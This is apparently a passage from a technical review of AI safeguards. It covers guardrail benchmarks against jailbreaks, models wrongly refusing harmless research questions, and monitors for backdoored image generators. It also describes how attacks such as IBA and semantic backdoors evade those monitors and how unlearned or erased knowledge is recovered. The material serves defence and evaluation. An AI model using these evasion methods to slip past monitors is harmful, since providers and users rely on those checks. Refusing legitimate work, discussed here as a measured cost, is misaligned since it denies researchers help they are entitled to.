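*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of its topic or the user's stated intent. Its five criteria are how much the request contributes to an attack, how harmful that attack could be, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. These criteria supply most of the inputs to the threshold formula, with potential harm bearing on M, defensive benefit on A, and expected legitimate use on h. A provider could then set a higher threshold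 for analyzing malware than for writing new malware, even though both kinds of request use similar terms.

### Comparing guardrails

Providers choosing a monitor often start from published rankings. A 2025 survey, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security), tests 13 versions of nine guardrails, meaning monitors and similar defences placed around a model. It attacks Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with nine kinds of jailbreak, and counts an attack as successful only if it gets a harmful response past both the model and the guardrail.

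The table shows some of the results. The last three columns are relative scores, from 0 for the worst of the 13 versions to 1 for the best.

| Guardrail | Average attack success | Speed | Memory | Few false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.7% | – | – | – |
| GuardReasoner, prompt only | 13.5% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| GuardReasoner, with response | 14.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| WildGuard, prompt only | 14.3% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
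| WildGuard, with response | 15.8% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard, with response | 22.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing before it decides, gave the best average protection but was slow and used the most memory. SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to each prompt, left the model easier to attack on average than it was with no guardrail. An automated attack that adapts over several turns succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and at least as often with 11 of the 13 guardrail versions.

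Prompt Guard came first overall because the researchers averaged five normalised scores with equal weight. But it classified 60% of the jailbreaks as safe, and a provider worried about weapons would care more about stopping attacks than saving memory. Adding or removing a very slow guardrail would also change every other guardrail's speed score, and could change the ranking.

The attack column alone doesn't give a reliable ranking either, because each guardrail had a different false-positive rate. WildGuard let slightly fewer attacks through when it read only the prompt, but it then flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, compared with less than 5% when it also read the response. The prompt-only version may just have been stricter. If the researchers had lowered the other version's threshold until it also flagged 10%, it might have stopped more attacks.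 Unless testers compare monitors at the same false-positive rate on the same harmless exchanges, they can rank one above another only if it both stops more attacks and flags fewer harmless exchanges.

Comparing monitors at the same false positive rate on a small benchmark may not be enough for a large service. Two monitors can catch the same share of attacks at a 5% false positive rate but very different shares at 0.05%, a rate that a service with millions of users might want. At 0.05%, 1,000 harmless prompts would produce one false alarm or none, so the survey's data can't show which monitor is best at that rate.

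### What providers should report

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, makes seven recommendations for more comparable reporting in its 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Developers would use shared benchmarks and report results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. They would also report, in a standard way, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. Each major deployment would be assessed separately, since a model's safeguards may differ by platform or customer.

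Under two further recommendations, developers would specify how safeguards must get stronger as models become more helpful for biological misuse, and how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. The last two recommendations cover access for researchers.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that an open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. But both figures are averages over many kinds of harm, and an average can hide failures concentrated in one of them. When Marshall and colleagues broke down their own results, one theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered.

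They also found that a report can go out of date within weeks. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12. The model names stayed the same, so a safeguard report needs a date as well as a description of the deployment.

Shared benchmarks don't measure how many ordinary customers a service turns away. To show this, providers would have to publish the share of real traffic they refuse, as Anthropic has done for its classifiers, ideally with separate figures for groups such as biologists. GovAI acknowledges a related gap in current evaluations, which concentrate on safeguards in the model and leave out parts of the wider system, including access controls and monitoring after release.

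### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Some evidence suggests that better safeguards can avoid the trade-off. Gemini's refusal rate rose 28 points on dangerous prompts but changed by no more than about two points on harmless ones. The new refusals came from filters around the model, which had previously accounted for no refusals. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, calls the trade-off "real but bounded" and concludes that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests.

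Scale AI's *Fortress*, which pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic, provides another example. Claude Opus 4, when allowed to reason first, had a better trade-off than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, with both a lower risk score (24.8 against 30.4) and fewer refusals of harmless prompts (1.9% against 13.2%).

Gemini had a lot of room to improve, however. Even after the change, it refused far fewer dangerous prompts than the strictest models, which also wrongly refuse the most harmless ones. Strict models can also reduce wrongful refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about as many dangerous prompts as Opus 4.7 but answered at least 86% of the harmless ones, up from 79%. This helps researchers, but roughly one harmless question in eight still goes unanswered, on a test that deliberately includes questions close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous.

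Once a provider has chosen a monitor, changing its threshold can reduce missed attacks or false positives, but not both. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), which describes a layered defence for biology, reports a balanced setting with few false positives and stricter settings that further reduce jailbreaks. OpenAI may have chosen a stricter setting for GPT-6 Astra, which refused more biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, both harmful and harmless. Those results alone can't show whether OpenAI improved the monitor, made it stricter or did both.

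Better monitors reduce the trade-off between blocking attacks and blocking ordinary users, sometimes substantially, but they don't eliminate it. That would require every harmful exchange to score higher than every harmless one, which is impossible when a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same words. A monitor also catches fewer attacks at the same false-positive rate when attackers adapt to it than it does on a fixed benchmark.

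### Trusted access for researchers

Information about the user can help distinguish requests with similar text. Marshall and colleagues propose three levels of access. Everyone could get answers about ordinary biology. Verified researchers could also get answers to 149 of the 398 prompts in the restricted set. The remaining 249, which concern the most catastrophic risks, would stay off limits to almost everyone.

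OpenAI already runs access programmes for life science researchers. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service after reviewing their safety and security controls. Organisations can also apply for access to the company's main models through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, by stating who they are and what they plan to do. A specialised life sciences model, announced in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September.

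In the threshold formula, vetting lowers h and raises A. Suppose that harmful requests are ten times rarer among vetted researchers, and that a wrongful refusal harms a laboratory ten times as much as an ordinary user. The required slope then rises from about 10 to about 1,000, and the best setting in the invented table changes from the medium threshold to the very high one. This calculation favors vetting because it uses the same curve for researchers and keeps M the same. A trained biologist could do more damage with a dangerous answer than an amateur, and a vetted account is more valuable to steal.

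GovAI recommends that developers who relax restrictions for vetted researchers add oversight to compensate. A provider might, for example, keep fuller logs for these accounts or have people review unusual projects. Researchers would give up some privacy in return for fewer refusals. Students, small laboratories and independent scientists may not qualify, so a provider still needs to improve its filters for the public.

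A scientific career is also weak evidence of harmless intent. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked accounts whose biological research could have supported weapons development. The CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) describes about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days, and five detailed cases. One involved help with a grant application for experiments on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) stresses that the company acted voluntarily.

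The users in the five cases were working scientists who had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. A careful check of their identity and location might have exposed this. Even with access to their conversations, Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm or were doing legitimate research.

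## When the hosted model itself may be backdoored

A provider that hosts a model trained by someone else can't be sure that the model is free of backdoors. Many companies download an image generator from a public site such as Hugging Face, fine-tune it on their own data and sell access to it. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in the weights, the model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger, then produces the output the attacker chose, which researchers call the target.

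### The backdoor threat model

The attacker does most of the work before the provider sees the model. They know the trigger and the target, and they can keep a copy of the weights to practise on. Once the service is running, they need only an ordinary account to send the trigger. They may not even need an account, because an innocent customer might type the trigger and become a victim of the attack. One published trigger, for example, is the phrase "beautiful cat".

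The defender has white-box access to the model but doesn't know the trigger, the target, the poisoned data or whether there is a backdoor. Researchers usually assume the defender also has a small set of harmless prompts. Searching for the trigger is impractical, since it could be a word, a phrase, an invisible character or a sentence structure. A runtime monitor instead has to decide, for each prompt, whether the model is processing it abnormally.

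### How an image generator uses a prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of steps, often 50. During training, developers mix noise into real images:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where x₀ is the image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as t increases. The network learns to predict ε from the noisy image, the step number and the prompt. To generate a picture, it begins at the noisy end, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models that most of this research uses, works on a compressed version of the image called a latent.

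The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention. Each position in the picture has a score for each token of the prompt. The softmax function turns these scores, S, into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, V:

R = softmax(S)V.

In a picture of a dog on a beach, the positions where the dog will appear normally give a lot of weight to "dog". The weights for one token across all positions form its attention map.

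### T2IShield and the attacks that followed

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a trigger tends to make the attention maps of all the other tokens look alike, probably because it has to suppress the rest of the prompt to produce its target. The simpler of its two detectors measures how far the maps are from their average and flags the prompt if the distance is too small. The other compares the structure of the maps in more detail. They add only 0.06% and 0.25% to the time needed to generate an image, but both need the maps from the whole generation process.

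The researchers set up both detectors using 3,000 harmless prompts and 3,000 triggered ones, so the detectors relied on earlier examples of the attacks. The researchers then tested them on new triggers and targets from the same two attacks, Rickrolling and Villan Diffusion. The simpler detector caught 97.8% of triggered prompts for Rickrolling and 95.8% for Villan Diffusion, but only 66.1% of its flags on Villan Diffusion were correct. If that test had equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts, as the full test set did, the detector flagged about half of the harmless ones.

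The same four researchers later built an attack that evaded their own detectors. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBA, a backdoor that is triggered by a sentence structure and trained to keep the attention maps looking normal. It succeeded 97.5% of the time, and the two T2IShield detectors flagged only 3% and 0.5% of the triggered prompts, compared with 9.64% and 6.34% of prompts on a clean model. EvilEdit, an earlier attack that edits the cross-attention weights directly, was almost as hard to detect.

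The team's next detector tracks how attention changes from one step to the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025) found that attention to the marker at the end of the prompt usually changes more slowly when a trigger is present. Their detector needs only the first five or six steps and takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, while T2IShield needs the full generation and takes about 3.2 seconds. Across five attacks, the better version of the new detector had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.5%, compared with 41.5% for the simpler T2IShield detector. But it scored only 60% on the BadT2I attack, and the researchers again used known triggered prompts to set it up.

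### SET: scaling cross-attention

Two monitors from 2026 learn only from harmless prompts. The first, SET, disturbs the model's attention and measures how much the result changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, multiply the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

R^λ = softmax(λS)V.

A factor below 1 evens out the weights, and a factor above 1 concentrates them on the highest-scoring token. In this invented example, a prompt has two tokens with values of 1 and 0, and the table gives the response at one position.

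| Scores of the two tokens | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 (normal) | λ = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 6 and 1 (one token dominates) | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Strengthening the scores changes the first response by 0.27 but the second by less than 0.01. Weakening them changes the second response more. A real trigger won't necessarily act like the dominant token here, and the researchers found that whether triggered prompts shift more or less than harmless ones depends on the attack. SET therefore learns what normal shifts look like and flags departures in either direction. It works as follows:

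1. Run the first five steps of generation normally and record the cross-attention responses at selected layers.
2. Repeat those steps with λ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. SET also scales self-attention, through which parts of the picture influence one another, so that the disturbance spreads further.
3. For each factor, step and layer, calculate the mean squared difference from the normal response.
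4. Use a small neural network to turn this list of differences into a point. The network's training on 1,000 harmless prompts puts most harmless points within a radius r of a centre c.
5. Flag the prompt if the squared distance from its point to c is more than r².

The researchers also prove that harmless and triggered prompts respond differently on average when λ is close to 1. However, the proof assumes that the two groups differ in their sensitivity to scaling, which is most of what a provider would want to know. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't cover values of λ as far from 1 as 0.2 or 20. The case for SET therefore depends on its experiments.

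The evaluation of the detector SET covered five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 1,000 prompts per attack, half of them triggered. On average, SET gave a triggered prompt a higher score than a harmless one 95.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the best earlier detector. This measure, the AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. With its learned threshold, SET classified at least 96.9% of prompts correctly on three of the attacks but only about 65% on EvilEdit and IBA, where guessing would give 50%.

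The paper doesn't report false-positive rates, but accuracy on a balanced test limits them. If T is the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, accuracy is (T + 1 − F)/2. An accuracy of 64.9% on IBA means T is only 29.8 percentage points higher than F. If SET flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught about 31% of the triggered ones. Its scores separated the two groups fairly well (AUROC 92.9%), but the threshold it learned from harmless prompts was in the wrong place.

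SET is also sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 harmless training prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5%, worse than chance, with 1,200. Using the first three steps instead of five lowered the average to 42.0%. A provider with no triggered examples has no obvious way to tell which settings work on its own model, so the headline result probably overstates how well SET would detect an unknown backdoor.

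The SET paper also doesn't report how much time the method adds. Using five factors over five steps implies 25 extra runs of the network, or about 50% more computation for a 50-step image. That is much more than T2IShield needs, although the provider could stop a flagged request early.

### NDDL: learning how normal images develop

The second monitor, NDDL, is designed to predict the model's behaviour without disturbing it. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) first run harmless prompts through the suspect model. At each step, they summarise the attention weights, the latent and the predicted noise as a list of numbers, r_t. These numbers include measures of how widely attention is spread over the tokens and how much the latent has changed since the previous step.

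They then train a small network to predict r_(t+1) from r_t and the step number. When a new prompt arrives, the monitor compares each prediction with what happened:

E_t = ‖r_(t+1) − r̂_(t+1)‖² / d,

where r̂_(t+1) is the prediction and d is the length of the list. It averages these errors over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. An average over the whole process could hide a brief disturbance, just as averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. The monitor flags a score above μ + mσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts, and m is a constant that sets how cautious it is.

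For each of five attacks, the researchers tested 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts, based on prompts from real users. Accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99% on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and results were similar on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. On two models with a newer architecture, tested with one attack each, accuracy fell to 91.2% and 92.3%. The researchers give no separate false-positive rate. Because half the prompts were harmless, 99% accuracy allows a false-positive rate of up to 2%, and 96.8% allows up to 6.4%. Even a 1% rate would be a nuisance for a provider whose model was clean, because every flag would be a mistake.

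The three kinds of measurement work much better together. On BadT2I, accuracy was 63.5% with attention alone, no higher with either of the other two alone, and 99% with all three. NDDL might therefore be harder to evade than a detector that relies on attention maps, though nobody has tested this. The researchers don't report how much time NDDL adds. It worked best on steps 16 to 30 of 50, so a provider would have to generate a good part of each image before deciding.

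NDDL can also help find the trigger. It replaces each token of a flagged prompt with bland words such as "the" and "of", and checks which replacements make the score fall. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, it recovered the full trigger in 98.8% of cases when the trigger was one token and 89.2% when it was a whole sentence. A provider that knows the trigger can block it with an ordinary input filter.

### An auditor who sees only the logs

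SET and NDDL both need the model's internal values, which a company may refuse to share with outsiders. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers an outside auditor with grey-box access, such as a government agency or a platform that resells access to many models. Under a contract, the provider shares the noise predictions that the model makes while generating each image, along with those for 500 clean prompts, but not the weights.

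The auditor calculates how much the prediction changes between neighbouring steps:

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_(t−1)),

where MSE is the mean squared difference. With a harmless prompt this follows a predictable curve, but a trigger often causes a spike at some point. The auditor flags the prompt if TNC_t exceeds μ_t + k_t·σ_t at any step in the first 60% of the process. Here μ_t and σ_t come from the clean prompts, and k_t varies from 2.5 at steps where the curve normally varies a lot to 6 where it is stable. A fixed, low k would raise too many false alarms.

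The method averaged 86.1% accuracy across five attack settings, each with 500 harmless and 500 triggered prompts. The best white-box detector, NaviT2I, averaged 75.1% in the same tests. The researchers report no noticeable added computation, since the model makes the noise predictions anyway. Again, they give no false-positive rate.

This table compares accuracy on Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5. Each column comes from a separate study, and a dash means the researchers did not report testing that attack.

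| Attack | Trigger | SET | NDDL | Backdoor Sentinel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rickrolling | Lookalike letter | 97.9% | 98.2% | – |
| Villan Diffusion | Chosen word | 96.9% | – | 96.2% |
| BadT2I | Invisible character or stock sentence | 99.3% | 99.0% | 91.2–93.8% |
| EvilEdit | Ordinary phrase | 65.1% | 98.5% | 74.4% |
| IBA | Sentence structure | 64.9% | – | – |
| MasqLoRA | Ordinary phrase | – | 98.2% | – |
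| STEBA | Opening words | – | 96.8% | – |
| Personalised backdoor | Made-up word | – | – | 74.9% |

NDDL looks far better than the other monitors on EvilEdit, but the tests in its study may have been easier. NaviT2I was 94.8% accurate on EvilEdit in the NDDL study, but only 61.2% in the SET study and 63.4% in the Backdoor Sentinel study. T2IShield also did much better in the NDDL study than in the other two. The studies used different prompts and sometimes different versions of the model, so the table can't show which monitor is best.

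The researchers also assume that the provider is honest and has deployed a backdoored model unknowingly. A provider that wanted to hide a backdoor could send logs from a clean model instead, and the audit would not detect the switch. Honest providers may worry that the logs would help someone copy their model. The researchers suggest analysing the logs inside a secure enclave that releases only the verdict, but they have not built or tested this.

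### The clean reference set

All three monitors learn what is normal from prompts that the defender believes to be harmless. Almost any collection of prompts will do if the trigger is an obscure character, but if it is a phrase like "beautiful cat", some of the reference prompts may set it off. The defender can look for odd images in the reference set, but might not notice a subtle target. Contaminated records badly damaged the detector for model copying that Liu, Guo and Dong tested, and could do the same to these monitors.

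The reference set also has to match the settings customers use. Many image generators let users adjust how closely the picture follows the prompt. In the Backdoor Sentinel tests, changing this setting without changing the reference data made detection much worse. Reference data recorded at the same setting restored detection, so a provider could keep a separate set for each setting. The choice of harmless prompts mattered less, with accuracy between 93.4% and 94.5% for three sources.

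### The internal trace

The monitors also depend on the trigger disturbing the model measurably. The NDDL paper states this assumption explicitly. If the network's prediction error on normal steps is at most η and the trigger adds a disturbance of size δ, the error on a triggered step is at least δ − η. Triggered steps are therefore certain to stand out only if δ is more than 2η, and a backdoor may not cause a disturbance that large.

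A backdoor such as EvilEdit can leave little trace. One version makes the model treat "beautiful dog" as "zebra". When a prompt contains that phrase, the model may be drawing a zebra in the normal way, which would explain why two of the three monitors performed poorly on this attack.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* by tying the trigger to a prompt's meaning, so that many different wordings activate the backdoor. The attack succeeded every time in their tests, while the detection rates of T2IShield, NaviT2I and a third detector fell to between 2% and 25.8%. None of the three monitors in the table has been tested against it.

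Another option is to disrupt triggers without detecting them. *PEPPER* (2025) describes a defence that rewrites each prompt to be longer and further from the original in meaning, but is meant to produce a similar picture. This requires no internal trace, but it changes every customer's request. It might also fail against a trigger that survives rewording.

### Attackers who train against the monitor

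An attacker who knows how a monitor works can try to train a backdoor that evades it, as IBA did with T2IShield. The 2025 study of changing attention discusses possible adaptive attacks. The SET paper mentions adaptive settings in its introduction but reports no attack trained against SET, although IBA is a useful test because its training targets attention-based detection in general. The NDDL paper reports no adaptive test either.

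Of the three 2026 studies, only *Backdoor Sentinel* reports attacks aimed at its own monitor. In one attack, the attacker trained the model to keep neighbouring noise predictions close together. Stronger training of this kind made detection worse, but it also degraded the images, even for harmless prompts, so a provider would be less likely to adopt the model. In another, the attacker trained a BadT2I backdoor only on the last 40% of the generation process, which the auditor doesn't check, and the backdoor never worked. Training on the first 60% instead produced a backdoor that always worked, but the auditor detected it with 93–94% accuracy.

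These tests are encouraging but narrow. The last steps of generation determine only fine detail, so the second result may not apply to an attacker who wants a faint mark rather than a different picture. The first attack was also fairly crude. IBA hid its traces from T2IShield with little loss of image quality, and a more careful attack on the noise predictions might do the same.

An attacker can also adapt after the model is in service. The trigger is fixed, but the attacker can vary the rest of the prompt and test each version on their own copy of the weights until a published monitor no longer flags the prompt. The tests of all three monitors used ordinary prompts containing triggers, not prompts tuned this way.

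The attacker can't retrain a model that the provider has already downloaded, so a monitor invented in 2026 may detect a backdoor designed to evade those of 2025. A provider that keeps its generation logs can recheck old prompts whenever a better monitor appears.

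## Monitoring compared with retraining, unlearning and pruning

A monitor tries to catch harmful exchanges as they happen, without changing the model. A provider can also change the model by retraining it, removing parts of it or keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Which approach works better depends on what the attacker can access, especially whether they might eventually get the model's weights.

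### Safety training and targeted tuning

Safety training continues a model's training on examples of good behaviour. In its simplest form, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then adjust the weights to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where x is a request, y is the desired answer, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces that answer. The results can be fragile. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes evidence that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them.

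Full safety training can adjust every weight in the model. NeST, which Behrouzi and colleagues designed for hosted models, adjusts very few:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. In each layer, fit a linear probe that separates the two kinds of prompt, and select the neurons with unusually large positive weights in the probe.
3. Group the selected neurons that respond to similar prompts.
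4. Train one shared change for each group, using refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones, and freeze everything else.

The new weights of a selected neuron i are

W′ᵢ = Wᵢ + U_g(i),

where Wᵢ is its original list of weights and U_g(i) is the change for its group. NeST therefore uses the same kind of signal as an activation probe, but uses it once, before deployment. The provider adds the changes to the weights, so the model runs as fast and as cheaply as before.

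On ten text models, NeST cut the average success rate of 1,000 fixed jailbreak prompts from 44.5% to 1.1%. Retraining all the weights cut it to 1.0%, but required training an average of 7.6 billion parameters per model instead of 0.4 million. On ten models that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine and finance, NeST lowered the success rate to 0.8%, after fine-tuning had raised it to 53.8%.

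NeST's lead over other lightweight methods is less certain. In the main test, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time after training with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small add-on to the weights. When a different guard model scored the same kind of test, the rates were 4.4% for LoRA and 3.9% for NeST. The researchers had also used LoRA in its smallest form. Two other methods, SN-Tune and one version of Circuit Breaker, left the models easier to attack than no defence did, which suggests that the setup didn't suit them.

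NeST also made the models less accurate. Average scores fell from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These losses are larger than those from Aremu and colleagues' watermark, though Behrouzi and colleagues call them minor. The retrained models refused only 0.9% of harmless prompts, but those prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the models would refuse a virologist's harmless questions.

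### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model and keep the rest. RMU, one of the best-known methods, scrambles the model's activations when it reads text on the unwanted subject. It minimises

L = Σ ‖h_t − c·u‖²

over the tokens of that text, where h_t is the list of activations at token t, u is a random direction and c is a constant. A second objective keeps the activations on other text close to what they were.

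A low score on questions about an unlearned subject doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They divided the material to be forgotten into two parts with little information in common and made the model unlearn both, then retrained it on the larger part and tested it on the smaller one. If the model could then answer questions about the smaller part, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

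The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Method | General knowledge | Cyber questions after unlearning | Cyber questions after relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
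| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU seems to have removed nearly all the knowledge, but relearning restored almost all of it. The model also lost 12 percentage points of general knowledge, which relearning might not restore.

Xiao and colleagues trace the problem to the directions in which activations vary. A few dominant directions, shared by many texts, account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes those, and relearning quickly changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction with variance σ² after T steps is about

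1 − e^(−aσ²T),

where a is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, MCU, therefore ignores the dominant directions when it calculates what to unlearn. CIR, an earlier technique, removes similar directions from each update to the weights.

The combination works far better than RMU and preserves almost all general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR, though, which cut the score after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2% before MCU was added. Adding MCU to plain RMU barely helped. The researchers did not test whether jailbreaks could recover the knowledge.

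Older methods can fail by accident. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. According to *KUDA* (2026), storing the weights at lower precision, as many hosts do to save memory, can also bring back supposedly removed information. The survey also describes a side effect in which words from the forbidden subject act like backdoor triggers and spoil the model's answers to innocent questions that contain them.

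Most of this evidence concerns people who can change the weights, which ordinary customers of a hosted service can't do unless it offers fine-tuning. But prompts alone can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge. *REBEL* (2026) describes an automated search that found such prompts for models treated with leading unlearning methods, and reports that standard tests had substantially understated how much was recoverable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small amount of related text in the prompt brought knowledge back. Unlearning makes harmful answers harder to get, but a provider that uses it still has reason to keep the monitor on.

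### Erasing concepts from image models

Concept erasure is the equivalent for image generators. The provider changes the model so that a prompt for a banned subject, such as nudity or a particular celebrity, produces something else. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) separates methods that only fine-tune the model from those that also train it against attempts to recover the concept. Some methods need no training and intervene while the model generates an image, which makes them closer to a runtime control.

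Here too, a concept can survive erasure. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports an attack in which the original model starts an image and a model with the concept erased finishes it. A classifier recognised the erased subject in 42.7% of the resulting images when the erasure method was UCE, and in 21–37% for versions of ESD. The paper's own method, HiRM-S, reduced this to 9.4% and kept 81.1% accuracy on unrelated subjects, compared with about 52% for two methods built to be robust. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) likewise found that the methods most resistant to recovery significantly damaged related concepts that the provider wanted to keep.

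An attacker who can only type prompts into a hosted service can't give it a half-finished image, so those recovery rates overstate the risk there. Published models have the opposite problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* that erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion doesn't stop someone who can still download the original.

### Pruning out a backdoor

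Pruning deletes parts of a network. It is better suited to removing backdoors than general knowledge, because a backdoor may depend on a small set of components that the model hardly uses for anything else.

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on image models that start from random noise and take no text prompt. The trigger is a pattern in the noise, the target is a chosen image or kind of image, and the attacker controls all of the training.

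Diff-Cleanse first searches for a pattern that makes the model's images unusually alike, since a backdoor makes different noise inputs produce the same target. It treats the model as backdoored if at least half of the images generated with that pattern are near-duplicates. It then removes the channels (groups of weights that act as a unit) that respond to the pattern, and briefly fine-tunes the rest. Removing about 1–2% of the channels was typically enough. In tests on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, it detected backdoors with nearly 100% accuracy and almost eliminated their effect, with little loss of image quality. Fine-tuning also worked with images generated by the compromised model, so a defender doesn't need the original training data.

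How the defender prunes matters. When the researchers deleted individual weights instead of whole channels, backdoors often returned after fine-tuning.

Diff-Cleanse is a counterexample to the idea that a provider should always monitor a suspect model instead of repairing it. A successful repair is done once and lasts even if the provider later publishes the model. But Diff-Cleanse deals with triggers in the input noise, and customers of a typical image service type words and never supply the noise. Jiang and colleagues left out text triggers because they argued that defenders could find them by checking the text encoder or the generated images. Later attacks, such as Chen, Jiang and colleagues' semantic backdoor, suggest that this was optimistic. Diff-Cleanse's results don't show whether pruning would work on backdoors with text triggers.

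### Filtering the training data

Data filtering keeps a model from learning unwanted material, whereas the methods so far try to remove it from a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained enough terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A gentler version sent some of those documents to a small classifier to check again. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

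The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with other defences lasted. One of those defences was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

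Filtering does not stop a model from using facts it never learned if someone includes them in the prompt. When the prompt included the summary of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped against this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about a 30th. Undoing the best version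 of the filter took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method.

The filtered model was also slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine. Like wrongful refusals, this loss affects legitimate users. It is harder to correct, because a provider can loosen a monitor's threshold for a virologist but can't quickly teach a model what it never learned. To filter out a danger discovered after training, a provider would also have to train the model again from the beginning.

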